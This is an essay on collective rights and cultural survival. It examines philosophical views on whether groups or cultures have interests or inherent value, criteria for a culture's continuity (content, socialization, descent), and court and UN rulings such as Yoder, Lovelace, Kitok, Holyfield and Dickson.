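In *Collective Rights* (2012), Miodrag Jovanović abandons the individualist foundation and defends value collectivism, the view that collective entities can have inherent value, independent of anything they contribute to their members' well-being. He bases this on international and national legal documents that recognize peoples' rights to govern themselves and to keep their cultures. He thinks only value collectivism makes good sense of those rights, particularly where a group does not organize its life around individual autonomy. He restricts such rights to groups that exist before the law recognizes them, such as nations and linguistic or religious communities, and denies them to companies and trade unions, which makes his list of group right-holders almost the reverse of French's.

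Newman replies that a theorist can recognize irreducible collective interests without claiming that the group has inherent value. He also calls Jovanović's theory "self-threatening," because governments already fear that group rights will override individual ones, and a theory that confirms this fear may lead them to recognize fewer group rights. Newman concedes that this does not make the theory false. It gives advocates of group rights a reason to keep quiet about value collectivism, but it does not bear on whether peoples matter in themselves.

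The appeal to law is a weaker point in Jovanović's case. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) protects those peoples against the destruction of their cultures, but governments could have voted for it entirely for the sake of the cultures' members. Inherent value would not give a nation interests either, just as it does not give a painting interests.

Another approach avoids the metaphysical dispute by treating the standing of peoples as a political matter. Michel Seymour, a Montreal philosopher, finds it in Rawls's late work. Seymour's *Political liberalism and the recognition of peoples* (2010) presents Rawls as treating persons and peoples as two independent sources of legitimate moral claims, neither subordinate to the other. Rawls does so without deciding whether individuals come before their communities or their communities form them. This gives citizens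 a way to deal with peoples fairly, but it does not answer Hartney's question of why peoples should count in addition to their members. Because Rawls's peoples have governments, the approach also supports Quebec's claims as a political community better than it supports the French language or French Canadian culture, which extends beyond the province.

### Cultures and species

A culture without interests may still have impersonal value, and is usually compared to a species in this respect. Habermas had rejected this comparison as an account of how cultures last, but it may still explain well why they matter.

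Steven Rockefeller, a scholar of religion, compared human cultures to forms of life in his comment on Taylor's essay in Taylor and colleagues' volume. He noted that many environmentalists no longer regard animals and rivers merely as resources for human use. He suggested that cultures, too, grow by natural processes, that each expresses the creative energy of the universe in a particular setting, and that each has intrinsic value whatever its use to other cultures. He added that a religious person may consider all of them sacred.

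Rockefeller thought that people's identity as human beings comes before their ethnic identity, and that democracy conflicts with any "absolute right" to cultural survival. He did not conclude that governments should make cultures last, and he thought Taylor's model for Quebec might gradually erode fundamental rights. In his view, all cultures in a democracy should give up values inconsistent with freedom and equality. A person can therefore regard a culture as sacred and still accept the freedom objection. Haksar, by contrast, suggests that only a being with irreducible consciousness can be sacred in the primary sense, and that groups can be sacred only derivatively.

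Arguments for the intrinsic value of species often begin by challenging people who ask what a species is for. Callicott, in *Intrinsic Value in Nature*, describes Edwin Pister, a California fishery biologist who worked to save small desert fishes from extinction. One of them, the Devil's Hole pupfish, was threatened by agricultural businesses pumping groundwater for irrigation. Pister and his allies took the case to the United States Supreme Court and won. People often asked him what good the fish was, and he eventually began to reply, "What good are you?" Callicott explains that the question makes people notice that they do not measure their own worth by their usefulness, and that they think they would be entitled to live even if they were good for nothing.

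Pister's reply shows that a useless thing can still have worth, but not that the pupfish has worth apart from its usefulness. A person who asks the question has a life that matters to her. Each fish may have one too, but a species does not. The American philosopher Paul Taylor defended respect for every living thing. According to a set of lecture notes, *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, he held that individual organisms have a good of their own but that the good of a species is only the total or average good of its organisms. According to the same notes, machines have no welfare, since a car's "need" for oil is really its owner's need. A defender of the member-based view could likewise say that a language's need for schools is really its speakers' need.

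Heyd, a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, doubts that impersonal value can do much to justify preserving either species or cultures. He points out that about 99.9 percent of the species that have ever lived are extinct and that nobody mourns the dinosaurs. People who want to save species want to save pandas and eagles but show little concern for bacteria or rats, which suggests that beauty, rarity or guilt moves them more than the value of species as such. Heyd thinks that neither the treasures of the Louvre nor natural diversity would have value in a world without people. Many people disagree about the Louvre and think the last person alive would be wrong to burn it down, even if nobody could ever visit it again.

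Heyd also questions whether one can measure diversity and then protect it. If one supermarket sells many kinds of soup and another sells many brands of a few kinds, which offers more variety depends on what the shopper wants. Similarly, a world of a thousand languages whose speakers all live much alike might be more or less diverse than a world of fifty languages and fifty ways of life. This is a good objection to anyone who wants to maximize diversity. It is weaker against someone who values Yiddish in particular and would not feel compensated if a new language elsewhere kept the total the same.

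Ronald Dworkin, whose imaginary auction Kymlicka had adapted, offered a different basis for the comparison in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He likened the evolution of a species to the making of a work of art, and thought it a "cosmic shame" if people destroy what that long process achieved. Heyd answers that only someone who tries can achieve anything, and evolution does not try. This objection is weaker against cultures, since people did make them, often with great effort and in the hope that they would last. Heyd accepts that respect for those people may be a reason to preserve a culture, but he also thinks that people may let their own creations die, whereas perhaps they may not destroy nature. He writes that cultures, unlike species, "could be said to have an interest in their perpetuation." The surrounding discussion concerns ancestors who wished to pass on their ways of life, so the phrase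 is best read as shorthand for their shared aim.

If a culture does have impersonal value, contrary to Heyd's view, people have a reason to preserve it but don't owe its preservation to anyone. A man who burns his own Rembrandt has done something bad, but he has not wronged the painting, and he cannot apologize to it or compensate it. On Raz's definition, a right needs a holder whose well-being justifies the duty, and impersonal value supplies no holder. Quebec's language act of 1974 left open to whom the province owed its duty to preserve French, and the best interpretation may be that the duty was real but owed to no one.

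A duty of this kind would not fall on the culture's members alone. If Cree is valuable in the way a Rembrandt is, taxpayers in Toronto and Osaka both have a reason to support it. Outsiders can pay for schools, recordings and dictionaries without interfering with any member's life. But they cannot speak Cree to Cree children at home, so full survival still depends on the members. Heyd observes that archives and reservations keep a record of a way of life that people no longer live. A record may still preserve part of what was valuable, and demanding the rest would mean asking people to spend their lives preserving something that matters whether or not it is good for them.

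### The test of the willing last members

These views lead to different conclusions about the case of the thousand members who all gladly adopt a neighboring culture. Heyd comes close to stating his conclusion when he remarks in a note that it is hard to justify saving cultures whose members have lost interest in their future. The other entries are inferences.

| View | Is anything harmed or lost? | Is anyone wronged? |
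|---|---|---|
| French | Nothing with standing, unless the thousand also had an organization | No |
| Hartney | Nothing of ultimate value, if the members' lives go as well as before | No |
| McDonald | Perhaps the group, while its members still felt bound to one another | Doubtful |
| Jones's collective conception | No shared interest remains to set back | No |
| List and Pettit | Nothing that matters apart from sentient beings | No |
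| Newman | Perhaps the collectivity | No |
| Jovanović | Yes, a group with inherent value | Possibly the group |
| Preda | Only if the group has an interest of its own, which she leaves open | Only if the group has moral standing |
| Rockefeller | Yes, something of intrinsic value | No |
| Heyd | Perhaps something that outsiders would have enjoyed | No |

McDonald's verdict depends on timing. He holds that the thousand are a group because they see themselves as bound to one another. As they gladly take up another way of life, that understanding presumably fades, and once it is gone there is no group left to wrong, even if a few of them still use the old language out of habit. He could object to the first members who left while everyone else still felt bound. But in the test all the members come to prefer the change, so nobody remains to hold the early leavers to their obligations.

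Newman can say the collectivity's life went badly, in his metaphorical sense. But he allows a group to make only demands that serve its members, and demanding that these thousand stay would not serve them. He might appeal to later members for whom the culture would have been good, but if it ends, other children will grow up in the neighboring culture instead and lack nothing they need.

Real cases are seldom so simple. Broadview Press' *Identity and Essence* (2011), an exercise for philosophy students, claims that the continuing destruction of aboriginal cultures now owes more to the attraction of another way of life than to government policy. This oversimplifies, since earlier governments did much to determine which way of life looks attractive and which languages parents can still teach. Jeffers (2015) takes that history into account in *The Ethics and Politics of Cultural Preservation*.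 He argues that people may preserve a culture for the sake of their group's continued existence, that doing so is praiseworthy, and that it can be obligatory as part of resistance to colonialism and racism. The willing thousand face neither, so on his view staying would have been admirable, but they do nothing wrong by leaving.

Only Jovanović's view allows that the group itself could be wronged, and he might not find a wrong here, since he would weigh the group's rights against those of the individuals. If he did, every member of the group would be a wrongdoer. None of them wants to press the group's claim, so outsiders would have to, presumably a government or a neighboring people. They would be telling a thousand contented adults that they must keep speaking their old language for the good of a group made up only of those same adults.

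## What counts as the same culture surviving, 1994 to 2014

In the case of the thousand willing members, their culture was assumed to have ended. Suppose instead that they stay in their valley and keep their own schools, newspaper and council, but over two generations adopt their neighbors' language and customs. One observer might say that their culture has died, and another that it has changed a great deal. Anyone who claims that a group has an interest in its culture's survival needs a way to decide which observer is right, and so does a government that spends money to help cultures survive.

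A culture might count as surviving as long as people keep its language, beliefs and practices, or as long as its members raise the next generation, whatever that generation comes to believe. Some writers also require that the people who carry on the culture descend from those who carried it before. The three criteria usually give the same result, because most children grow up in their parents' community and learn its ways.

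### Sameness of content

The content criterion explains why it is natural to say that a culture is gone when its people have stopped speaking its language and performing its rites. It works less well for living cultures, because they change. By 1970 French Quebecers had given up much of what a parish priest in 1940 would have called the core of their way of life. Kymlicka distinguished a culture's existence from its character to allow for such changes, but he said little about how to recognize what persists, and conceded that defining cultural communities was a "vexed problem."

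Members of a culture also disagree with one another at any given time. The political theorist Alan Patten (2011), in *Rethinking Culture*, considers several ways of defining a culture by its content and finds that they all fail for this reason. Hardly any group has a belief that all of its members hold and nobody else does. A looser definition could list twenty typical beliefs and practices and count anyone who has enough of them. But requiring eighteen would exclude some members, such as those who don't share the group's religion or cook its food, while requiring only five would include many people from neighboring groups.

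The anthropologist Clifford Geertz looked to public meanings instead of private beliefs. Social convention gives a wink its meaning, whatever the person winking thinks, and a culture might be a structure of such meanings. Patten answers that people dispute public meanings too. A crucifix on a Quebec classroom wall, for example, may stand for faith, for heritage or for the power of priests. If every such dispute marks a boundary between cultures, a single town contains dozens of cultures. But if one culture can contain all these disputes, it is hard to see why the whole world is not a single culture.

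In his draft *Cultural Success*, Patten considers whether language is the content that matters for a culture's survival. This would explain why French Quebec survived the Quiet Revolution, since its people kept speaking French. But he thinks Irish culture is alive and well even though most Irish people no longer speak Irish.

The content criterion also makes survival an unattractive goal. A government would have to decide which beliefs make up the culture and then protect them against members who had stopped holding them. Saving French Quebec in this sense would have meant preventing the Quiet Revolution.

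In *Immigration and the Significance of Culture* (2007), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler reached a similar conclusion by considering migration. He argues that immigration inevitably changes both the newcomers and the society they join, so attempts to stop the change are misdirected. In his view, immigrants have no general right to resist changes the host society asks of them, and the host society has no general right to constrain immigrants to preserve its national culture. People legitimately preserve a tradition when they extend it creatively.

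Preserving a culture cannot mean keeping it unchanged, because even an identical performance becomes a different activity when the life around it changes. For example, a Greek family in Montreal that wants to keep Easter will celebrate it in an apartment, with children who answer their grandmother in French. Their Easter will become different from the one in Greece, which will also be changing. If the family instead repeated the Easter of 1978 in every detail, by 2007 they would be staging a historical re-enactment.

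Scheffler's formula does not settle which changes extend a tradition and which abandon it. Similarity cannot settle this either, since an extension may resemble the original less than a stranger's imitation does. The difference seems to depend on whether the person making the change learned the tradition from others and is working from what they taught her. Patten builds his account on facts of this kind, about how people acquired their practices.

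### The social lineage account

Patten starts from a suggestion he finds in Kymlicka, that a culture changes when its members choose to alter it and disappears when outsiders impose the alteration. But members can also choose to leave a culture altogether. Patten's example, taken from an article by John Terborgh, is Misael, a Machiguenga man from a remote part of the Peruvian Amazon. People at home admired his skill with a bow. He moved his family to the river port of Boca Manu, where he could find only menial work, because its school was better than the missionary school in his village. His children will grow up among Spanish-speakers. If enough families do the same, Machiguenga culture will disappear within a generation or two, even though nobody forced them to leave.

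Terborgh described the loss in terms of the culture's content, saying that the children would not shoot like their father, speak his language or think like a Machiguenga. His critics replied that Machiguenga life had always been changing, through contact with the Incas, the Spanish, missionaries, and rubber and oil companies. Patten thinks Terborgh was right that the culture was being lost but wrong about the reason, which in Patten's view was that Machiguenga adults were losing control over how the next generation grows up.

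On Patten's account, a culture continues to the extent that its existing members control the socialization of a successor group, which may consist of their children, immigrants or other newcomers. Socialization includes everything that shapes people's beliefs and values, from families and schools to workplaces, the media and language. Members control an institution if they hold most of the positions of authority in it, or if most of the other participants already come from the group. A culture is lost when it has no successor group. Patten offers this as an account of what a culture's death consists in, not of what causes it.

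The same idea explains what makes a culture distinct. For Patten, people share a culture through "shared subjection to a common formative context" that differs from the one in which outsiders grew up. He compares this to the way most biologists define a species, as a population that breeds apart from others and not as a set of traits. His definition allows members of a culture to disagree, just as two sisters can have the same upbringing even if one takes over the family farm and the other never speaks to her parents again.

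A culture can survive in this sense without remaining a single culture. Patten observes that the cultures of France and French Canada in 1800 both continued the French culture of 1600. They were by then two cultures, so they could not both be identical to the earlier one. This complicates the claim that a culture has an interest in its own survival. If the French culture of 1600 had such an interest, its continuation in France was enough to satisfy it, even if French culture had disappeared from Canada, though that loss would have mattered to French Canadians.

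*Cultural Success* gives an example that completely separates socialization from content. Half of a small rural group moves to a city, where its children attend the majority's schools and marry into the majority. The other half stays behind and keeps running its own institutions. By chance, both halves end up with exactly the same beliefs and practices. Patten concludes that the migrants have lost their culture, while those who stayed behind have changed theirs. By the same reasoning, the thousand who stayed in their valley and kept their schools and council have changed their culture rather than lost it, however closely they now resemble their neighbors.

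The draft also divides a culture's success into survival and flourishing. A culture survives if at least some of the processes that pass it on still work. It flourishes if they work across most areas of life and the culture could withstand a serious demographic, economic or technological shock. A language that depends on one village school may be surviving, but it is not flourishing, because the school's closure could end it. Patten thinks the Quiet Revolution helped French Quebec flourish, since francophones ran the institutions that replaced the old ones.

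Whether anyone owes a culture this success is a separate question. In *Equal Recognition* (2014), Patten argues that each person should have a fair opportunity for self-determination, meaning a fair chance to pursue the commitments she actually has. In *Cultural Preservation and Liberal Values* (2013), he says liberal principles contain no general right to cultural preservation. People can complain if the state treats their language or traditions less favorably than others', but not merely because their culture is declining.

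Scheffler thinks that liberal freedoms are enough here and that justice for immigrants includes no special cultural rights. Patten replies that cultures sometimes have to adapt through public institutions, which individuals cannot create just by exercising their freedoms. In *Equal Recognition: A Reply to Four Critics* (2015), he adds that a state could respect everyone's basic liberties and still favor the majority's culture. Both men accept that cultures will change, but they disagree about what the state owes people who want their culture to last.

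### Objections to Patten's account

The political theorist William James Booth objected that Patten's account is circular. To trace a line of members who bring up new members, one must already know which culture they belong to, and Booth suspected that Patten relied on shared content to determine this. Patten answers that socialization can make people members of a culture even if nobody regarded them as members beforehand. When a Somali family moves to the United States and its children go through American schools, they become culturally American, though nobody thought of them as American when they arrived. On Patten's account, a culture begins when a group first comes under strong influences that outsiders do not share. This avoids the circularity but makes the boundaries of a culture a matter of degree.

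Booth also argued that the British conquest of New France should count as the end of its culture, because the settlers lost control of their own affairs. Patten replies that government is only one of the institutions that shape people as they grow up. The British made no determined attempt to turn the inhabitants into English-speakers, and francophones went on controlling much of their community's cultural life. His reply seems right about Quebec. It also implies that a group can lose its independence without losing its culture, and that sovereignty is at most a means of cultural survival.

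In *What makes culture special?*, Anne Phillips (2017) centers her criticism on the control that groups exert over their members. She welcomes Patten's frankness about this power but finds it odd that it should help qualify a group for rights. A miner's son who goes to university may no longer feel at home with his parents, who cannot pass on their way of thinking to his children. Parents who expected to arrange their children's marriages may lose that power after moving abroad. Both families have lost something cultural, but few liberals would try to reverse either loss. Phillips suspects that Patten favors language groups, Indigenous peoples and national minorities partly because they once had especially effective ways of forming the young. She would instead give weight to histories of dispossession and discrimination that still produce inequality.

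Patten can partly answer Phillips, because he bases cultural rights on fair treatment and not on how much control a group had in the past. He also thinks liberals should encourage changes in illiberal cultures, even if this reduces the control of their dominant members. But Phillips's examples still show that a break in socialization is not by itself a reason for anyone to intervene, so his account gives a test for when a culture has ended but not for whether that is regrettable.

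His definition of control also has a technical problem. He counts a group's members as controlling a school if they run it *and/or* if many of the pupils come from the group. By the second criterion, Indigenous people would seem to have controlled the residential schools to which some governments sent Indigenous children, even though non-Indigenous people ran them. Yet Patten rightly describes such schools as brutal attempts to extinguish a culture. He needs to give more weight to who runs a school than to how many of its pupils come from the group.

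Patten's account also fits Quebec's aim less closely than his use of the province suggests. Suppose Quebecers gradually took up English but still ran their own schools, newspapers and government, and brought up their children among themselves. Patten would have to say that their culture had survived, as he says of the Irish. Few supporters of la survivance would agree, because they wanted to last as a French-speaking people. Patten can reply that much socialization happens through language, and that English-speaking Quebecers would soon watch television from Toronto and work for Boston firms. That is probably true, but it makes French a means of keeping Quebecers' upbringing separate, whereas the language laws treated French itself as the thing to save.

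Finally, the account might count too many groups as cultures, since counties, families and the two sexes all have distinctive upbringings. Patten answers that many families pass on what the wider society teaches, and that institutions which treat boys and girls differently still belong to one culture. He also requires an upbringing to differ enough to matter for the moral reasons people have for caring about culture, so what counts as a culture is "not a freestanding fact of social reality" but depends partly on the questions people ask. This is harmless if only members have interests, but awkward for anyone who thinks a culture has an interest of its own, because whether a culture has an interest that can be thwarted should not depend on an investigator's purposes.

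### Appiah's condition of descent

Appiah stated a stricter condition in *Identity, Authenticity, Survival* (1994), where he argued that survival policies threaten the autonomy of future people. On his account, advocates of survival want one generation to hand Quebec's French and Quebec's practices on to the next, and the later generations "should be the descendants of the current population." If Canada paid a group of unrelated people to carry on French Canadian culture on an island in the South Pacific, this "simply would not meet the need."

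The example is convincing against the content criterion, since the islanders could reproduce every song and recipe. It is less convincing as an argument for descent, because ancestry is not the only difference between the islanders and French Canadians. The islanders also live far away, practise the culture for money, and need not have been brought up by French Canadians. If francophone couples in Trois-Rivières adopted babies from the island and raised them as their own, most francophones would surely accept the children as successors, although they have no French Canadian ancestors. And if the paid islanders turned out to be descended from a ship's crew that left Quebec in 1850 and forgot its French, the scheme would hardly be more satisfying. The break in socialization explains most of what is wrong with it.

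Descent also fits badly with what Quebec did. Bill 101 sent the children of Greek and Italian immigrants to French schools, and the government counted on them to help keep the language going. In the earlier invented example, a group of a million held its size because 80 percent of newcomers' children joined it. If the newcomers' families never married into the older ones, only about 269,000 of the million would descend from the original members after four generations. The group would have lost almost three-quarters of its people by the standard of descent, but none by the standard of socialization. If the families did intermarry, most people in the group would soon have some ancestor among the original members, so the standard of descent would exclude few of them.

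Patten admits that his account resembles a theory of race or ethnicity, because all three trace a line back through time. In Iceland, the lines of descent and institutional inheritance largely coincide, since most of the population descends from the Norse settlers whose institutions it inherited. Elsewhere, people of every origin pass through institutions that other people's ancestors established. The difference matters politically because a Greek girl who goes through Montreal's French schools can become part of the culture on Patten's account, but not on one that requires descent from its earlier members.

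Appiah distrusted the aim he was describing, but many people may have it. A grandmother who wants French to survive may be thinking of her family as much as her culture. She may want her own grandchildren to speak it, and may take little comfort in strangers speaking it.

### Four cases

The verdicts below are inferences from the three criteria. The last column uses Appiah's condition, which requires both transmission and descent.

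| Case | Same content | Continuous socialization | Transmission to descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption into the group | Survives | Survives | Survives only if adopted children count as descendants |
| Mass conversion of outsiders | Survives | Survives if members taught the converts | Does not survive |
| Revived language | Returns, at least in part | Broken, unless other institutions continued | Broken, though descendants may revive it |
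| Archive that nobody uses | Survives only as a record | Does not survive | Does not survive |

Adoption is the easiest case for socialization but an awkward one for descent. A group that can have no more children might adopt its entire next generation. If descent means biological ancestry, the group's culture ends when the parents die, even though the children they raised still take part in it. A defender of descent can avoid this result by counting adopted children as kin. But the reason for counting them is presumably that the group brought them up, so the criterion then relies on socialization.

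On Patten's account, whether a culture survives through mass conversion depends on who taught the converts. Suppose 50,000 people abroad take up a dying group's language, religion and customs. If the group's last members ran the converts' schools and congregations, the culture continues, because successors don't have to be related to their teachers. If the converts taught themselves from films and grammar books, no member of the original group controlled their upbringing, and they have copied the culture more than continued it. On the content criterion, both groups of converts are equally good successors. Neither would satisfy someone who wants her own descendants to carry on the culture.

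Even under the content criterion, an unused archive counts for little, because beliefs and practices need people who believe and practice them. An archive can preserve them only as a score preserves a symphony that no orchestra plays. The archive may be worth funding, because someone may later revive what it records, but members who wanted their culture carried on have not got what they wanted.

Patten notes that revivals usually start with people who already identify with the culture and seek out its remaining members or, if there are none, its texts and recordings. He allows that a culture's history may include "moments of apparent extinction followed by revival." But if nobody brought up the revivers in the culture, the chain he uses to define continuity has broken, and strictly they have founded a new culture modelled on the old one. He can say that the new speakers share a distinct culture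 once they have a common upbringing of their own, but not that this culture existed all along.

But reviving a language is different from reviving a culture. Jews kept using Hebrew for prayer and scholarship during the centuries when almost nobody spoke it at home, and their religious institutions kept raising new members. Its return as a mother tongue was therefore a change within a continuing tradition. Cornish had no such institutions when enthusiasts reconstructed it in the twentieth century, largely from medieval texts. On Patten's account, the Hebrew revival has a much stronger claim to continuity, even if both sets of speakers are equally fluent and equally proud of their ancestors.

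The right criterion depends partly on whose interest survival is meant to serve. If it serves an aim that members share, they can decide what they want to last, and some may care about the language while others care about their own grandchildren. A philosopher can point out what their criterion would demand of other people, but cannot tell them that it is wrong. If the interest belongs to the culture itself, nobody is entitled to choose the criterion, and it has to come from what a culture is.

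The choice also affects the freedom objection. If only descendants can carry the culture on, no newcomer can replace a child who declines, so a government determined to preserve the culture has a reason to pressure that particular child. If socialization is enough, anyone willing to join can take her place, so the group still needs recruits but does not need her in particular.

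## Group survival in the courts and in Quebec's schools, 1972 to 2026

A group's survival sometimes requires something that a member would rather not give. Courts and human rights bodies have settled such disputes, and their reasons show whether they thought the competing interest belonged to the group itself or only to its other members. Most of the groups were religious or Indigenous communities far smaller than French Quebec.

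### The Amish and high school

Wisconsin required children to attend school until they turned sixteen. Three fathers in Green County, two Old Order Amish and one from a related Mennonite church, kept their children at home after eighth grade, and a county court fined them five dollars each. The fathers believed that high school would endanger their own salvation and their children's. Wisconsin's highest court overturned the convictions, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972).

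John Hostetler, a scholar of Amish society, testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy the Amish church community in the United States. The Amish accepted eight years of school because farmers need to read the Bible and deal with outsiders. They objected to the next two years because that is when adolescents learn farm and household work and prepare for adult baptism, when they promise to live by the church's rules. Wisconsin did not challenge this testimony. In Patten's terms, the state was about to take over part of the socialization that creates a successor group.

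Chief Justice Warren Burger relied heavily on the threat to the community, but only as evidence of how severely the law burdened the parents. He wrote that the parents' right to practice their religion decided the case, since the state had prosecuted them. He added that a way of life based on secular values has no such protection, and gave Henry Thoreau's retreat to Walden Pond as an example. A village of unbelieving farmers with the same customs and an equally long history would therefore have lost. Burger came closest to recognizing an interest of the group in a footnote, where he described the exemption as allowing a centuries-old religious society to survive free of a heavy impediment. Even there, he justified the exemption by the state's duty of neutrality toward religions.

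The state argued that some children would leave the Amish and need the extra schooling. Burger thought this speculative, because nothing in the record showed that those who left became a burden on anyone. Justice Byron White thought the case was closer. He joined the majority because the children already had eight years of school and because he could not say that the state's interest in two more years outweighed the importance of the Amish practice to the sect's survival. But he pointed out that some Amish children might want to become physicists or ballet dancers, and that many did leave the community.

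Justice William Douglas dissented in part. Only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she shared her father's objection to high school. Douglas wanted the Wisconsin courts to hear the other two before granting their fathers an exemption, because the decision put the children's future at risk. The majority answered that nobody had claimed the children disagreed with their parents, and left open what a court should do if a child did.

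Douglas cited a defection rate of 30 percent in one Pennsylvania church and reports of up to 50 percent elsewhere. In the earlier model of transmission, a group that keeps 70 percent of its children needs about 1.43 children per member, or just under three per couple, to maintain its size. Amish couples commonly have six or more. The Amish could lose many of their children and still grow, so their survival did not depend on keeping any particular child. They also ask each young adult to accept or refuse baptism, which resembles the freedom to say yes or no that Habermas defended. But that freedom is worth less to someone who left school at fourteen and was trained only for farm life.

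### Who belongs to the Maliseet

Sandra Lovelace grew up as a Maliseet on the Tobique Reserve in New Brunswick. In 1970 she married a man without Indian status and lost her own under Canada's Indian Act, which let men who married non-Indians keep theirs. When the marriage ended she went back to Tobique with her children, but she had no right to live there, and the band council gave registered Indians priority for housing. She complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors a treaty on civil and political rights.

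Canada's government admitted that the rule needed reform but defended the act as protection for the Indian minority. It said nineteenth-century legislators had seen non-Indian men as a greater threat to reserve land than non-Indian women. It added that Indians were divided over equal rights for women, and that it did not want to endanger their communities by changing the law without consulting them.

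In *Sandra Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), the UN Human Rights Committee applied article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right of "persons belonging to" a minority to enjoy their culture together with the rest of their group. The committee decided that Lovelace belonged to the Maliseet, even though she had lost her status under the Indian Act, because she had grown up among them and kept her ties. She could not enjoy that culture with other members outside the reserve, because no such community existed there. The committee accepted that a government may limit who lives on a reserve to protect its resources and preserve its people's identity, but found that excluding Lovelace was neither reasonable nor necessary for those purposes.

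The right belonged to Lovelace as a member of the tribe. The committee treated the tribe's identity only as a possible reason for limiting her right, and did not say whether that reason concerned the tribe itself or its other members.

Canada's own figures cast doubt on how well the rule preserved anything. From 1965 to 1978, an average of 510 Indian women a year married non-Indian men, while 1,012 married Indian men, so about a third of the women who married lost their status. The act also gave Indian status to non-Indian women who married Indian men, about 448 a year. The law doesn't fit Patten's criterion of socialization, because the women who lost status had grown up in the culture and the women who gained it had not. Nor does it fit the criterion of descent, since Lovelace had Maliseet ancestry and the incoming wives did not. Parliament repealed the rule in 1985.

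### Reindeer and the minority as a whole

In its next important case, the committee ruled against the member. Ivan Kitok came from a Sami family that had bred reindeer in northern Sweden for more than a century. A 1971 law reserved herding rights for members of Sami villages, which are legal associations of herders. A herder who took up another occupation for three years could lose his membership, and Kitok had lost his. The village of Sörkaitum refused to readmit him, and Sweden's courts found no special reason to overrule it.

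Sweden's government argued that the real conflict was between Kitok and other Sami. It said the pastures could feed about 300,000 reindeer, enough to help support no more than 2,500 of the country's 15,000 to 20,000 Sami. Doubling the number of herders would cut the average herd from 120 animals to 60, and perhaps none of the herders could then make a living. Kitok replied that the villages gave members extra votes for every hundred reindeer they owned, so the larger owners decided who could join. He thought excluding people like him was dividing the Sami and speeding their assimilation.

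In *Ivan Kitok v. Sweden* (1988), the UN Human Rights Committee held that an individual could not complain about a violation of self-determination, because the treaty gives that right to peoples. The Committee considered Kitok's claim under article 27 instead. It had "grave doubts" about a law under which an ethnic Sami might not count as Sami, but it found no violation. It wrote that a restriction on one member must have a reasonable and objective justification and be necessary for the "continued viability and welfare of the minority as a whole." The Committee noted that the village still let Kitok graze his reindeer, hunt and fish, though not as of right.

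The committee attributed this test to *Lovelace*, but in that decision it had referred to preserving the tribe's identity and had not mentioned the welfare of a minority as a whole. The new wording can support a group interest but does not require one. If having too many herders would ruin the living of all of them, the 2,500 existing herders have an ordinary interest in limiting the number and in being the ones who stay. The committee did not ask how far the village's decision served the Sami as a people and how far it served those who already had reindeer, although Kitok's complaint about the voting rules had raised that issue.

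### The Choctaw twins

In the 1970s, studies presented to the United States Congress found that 25 to 35 percent of Indian children had been separated from their families, and that about 90 percent of the placements were in non-Indian homes. Calvin Isaac, chief of the Mississippi Band of Choctaw Indians, told Congress that social workers who did not understand Indian family life were removing children from their families. He called children "the only real means for the transmission of the tribal heritage." In 1978 Congress passed the Indian Child Welfare Act, which gave tribal courts exclusive authority over custody cases involving Indian children domiciled on a reservation.

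In December 1985 a Choctaw woman who lived on the tribe's Mississippi reservation gave birth to twins in Gulfport, about 200 miles away. She and the father, who was also Choctaw, wanted a non-Indian couple, Orrey and Vivian Holyfield, to adopt them. A state court granted the adoption within a month of the birth, and two months later the tribe asked it to set the adoption aside. The state courts refused, reasoning that the twins had never been on the reservation and that their parents had given them up voluntarily.

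In *Mississippi Band of Choctaw Indians v. Holyfield* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the Mississippi courts by six votes to three. Justice William Brennan held that newborns take their mother's domicile, so the twins in the case had been domiciled on the reservation from birth. Their parents' wishes could not change this, because Congress had also been concerned about how losing children affected the tribes. Brennan quoted with approval a Utah court's statement that the tribe has an interest in the child "distinct from but on a parity with the interest of the parents."

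Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought Congress had mainly wanted to stop officials from taking children from Indian parents, and had given the tribe rights in order to help those parents. The majority had instead closed the state courts to a mother who had deliberately chosen them. Stevens pointed out that the act lets either parent block a transfer to the tribal court when a child lives off the reservation. In some cases, therefore, Congress had given the tribe's interest less weight than the word "parity" suggests.

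Brennan's opinion recognizes an interest of the group more clearly than either of the committee's decisions. The tribe could go to court in its own name, against two of its own members, to protect its future. But Brennan gave the tribe only the authority to choose the twins' home through its own court, and the tribe's lawyer confirmed that this court could let the adoption stand. The Choctaw court later allowed Vivian Holyfield to keep the children. The tribe also had an organized government with judges and a membership roll, which French or List and Pettit would readily count as an agent, and a culture without such organization could not have brought the case.

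The tribe's claim relied on descent, since nobody had yet raised the twins in any culture. A group that could replace lost children with willing outsiders would have had less reason to insist on these two. But many witnesses before Congress had also described the harm to children, who grew up thinking of themselves as white and discovered as teenagers that white society did not see them that way. The judges did not have to choose between the tribe's interest and the children's. Our Tupelo's *Mississippi Choctaws celebrate high court ruling on tribal sovereignty* reports that the Supreme Court cited Isaac's testimony again when it upheld the act against a constitutional challenge in 2023.

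### A council seat in Old Crow

The Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation governs itself from Old Crow, a Yukon village about 800 kilometers north of Whitehorse. Its constitution requires the chief and councillors to live on its settlement land or move there within fourteen days of their election. Cindy Dickson, a citizen who lived in Whitehorse, wanted to stand for council. She could not move because her son needed medical care that Old Crow did not offer, according to iNFOnews' *Supreme Court upholds First Nation election requirement, rules that Charter applies*. She argued that the rule violated her right to equality under the Canadian Charter.

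The judges of the Supreme Court of Canada divided three ways in *Dickson v. Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation* (2024). A majority of four held that the Charter binds the First Nation because it is a government, and that its rule requiring leaders to live on its settlement land did, on its face, infringe Dickson's right to equality. They still upheld the rule under section 25, which says that the Charter's guarantees must not diminish the Aboriginal, treaty or other rights of Aboriginal peoples. They read this as covering rights that protect "Indigenous difference," meaning interests connected with Indigenous peoples' distinct cultures, their prior occupation of the land and sovereignty over it, or their treaties. They reasoned that living on the land keeps leaders connected to it and helps the First Nation "resist the outside forces that pull citizens away from its settlement land."

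Justices Sheilah Martin and Michelle O'Bonsawin would have struck the rule down. They thought that section 25 did not cover it and that the First Nation had not justified it as a reasonable limit. Justice Malcolm Rowe would have upheld it because, in his view, the Charter did not apply at all.

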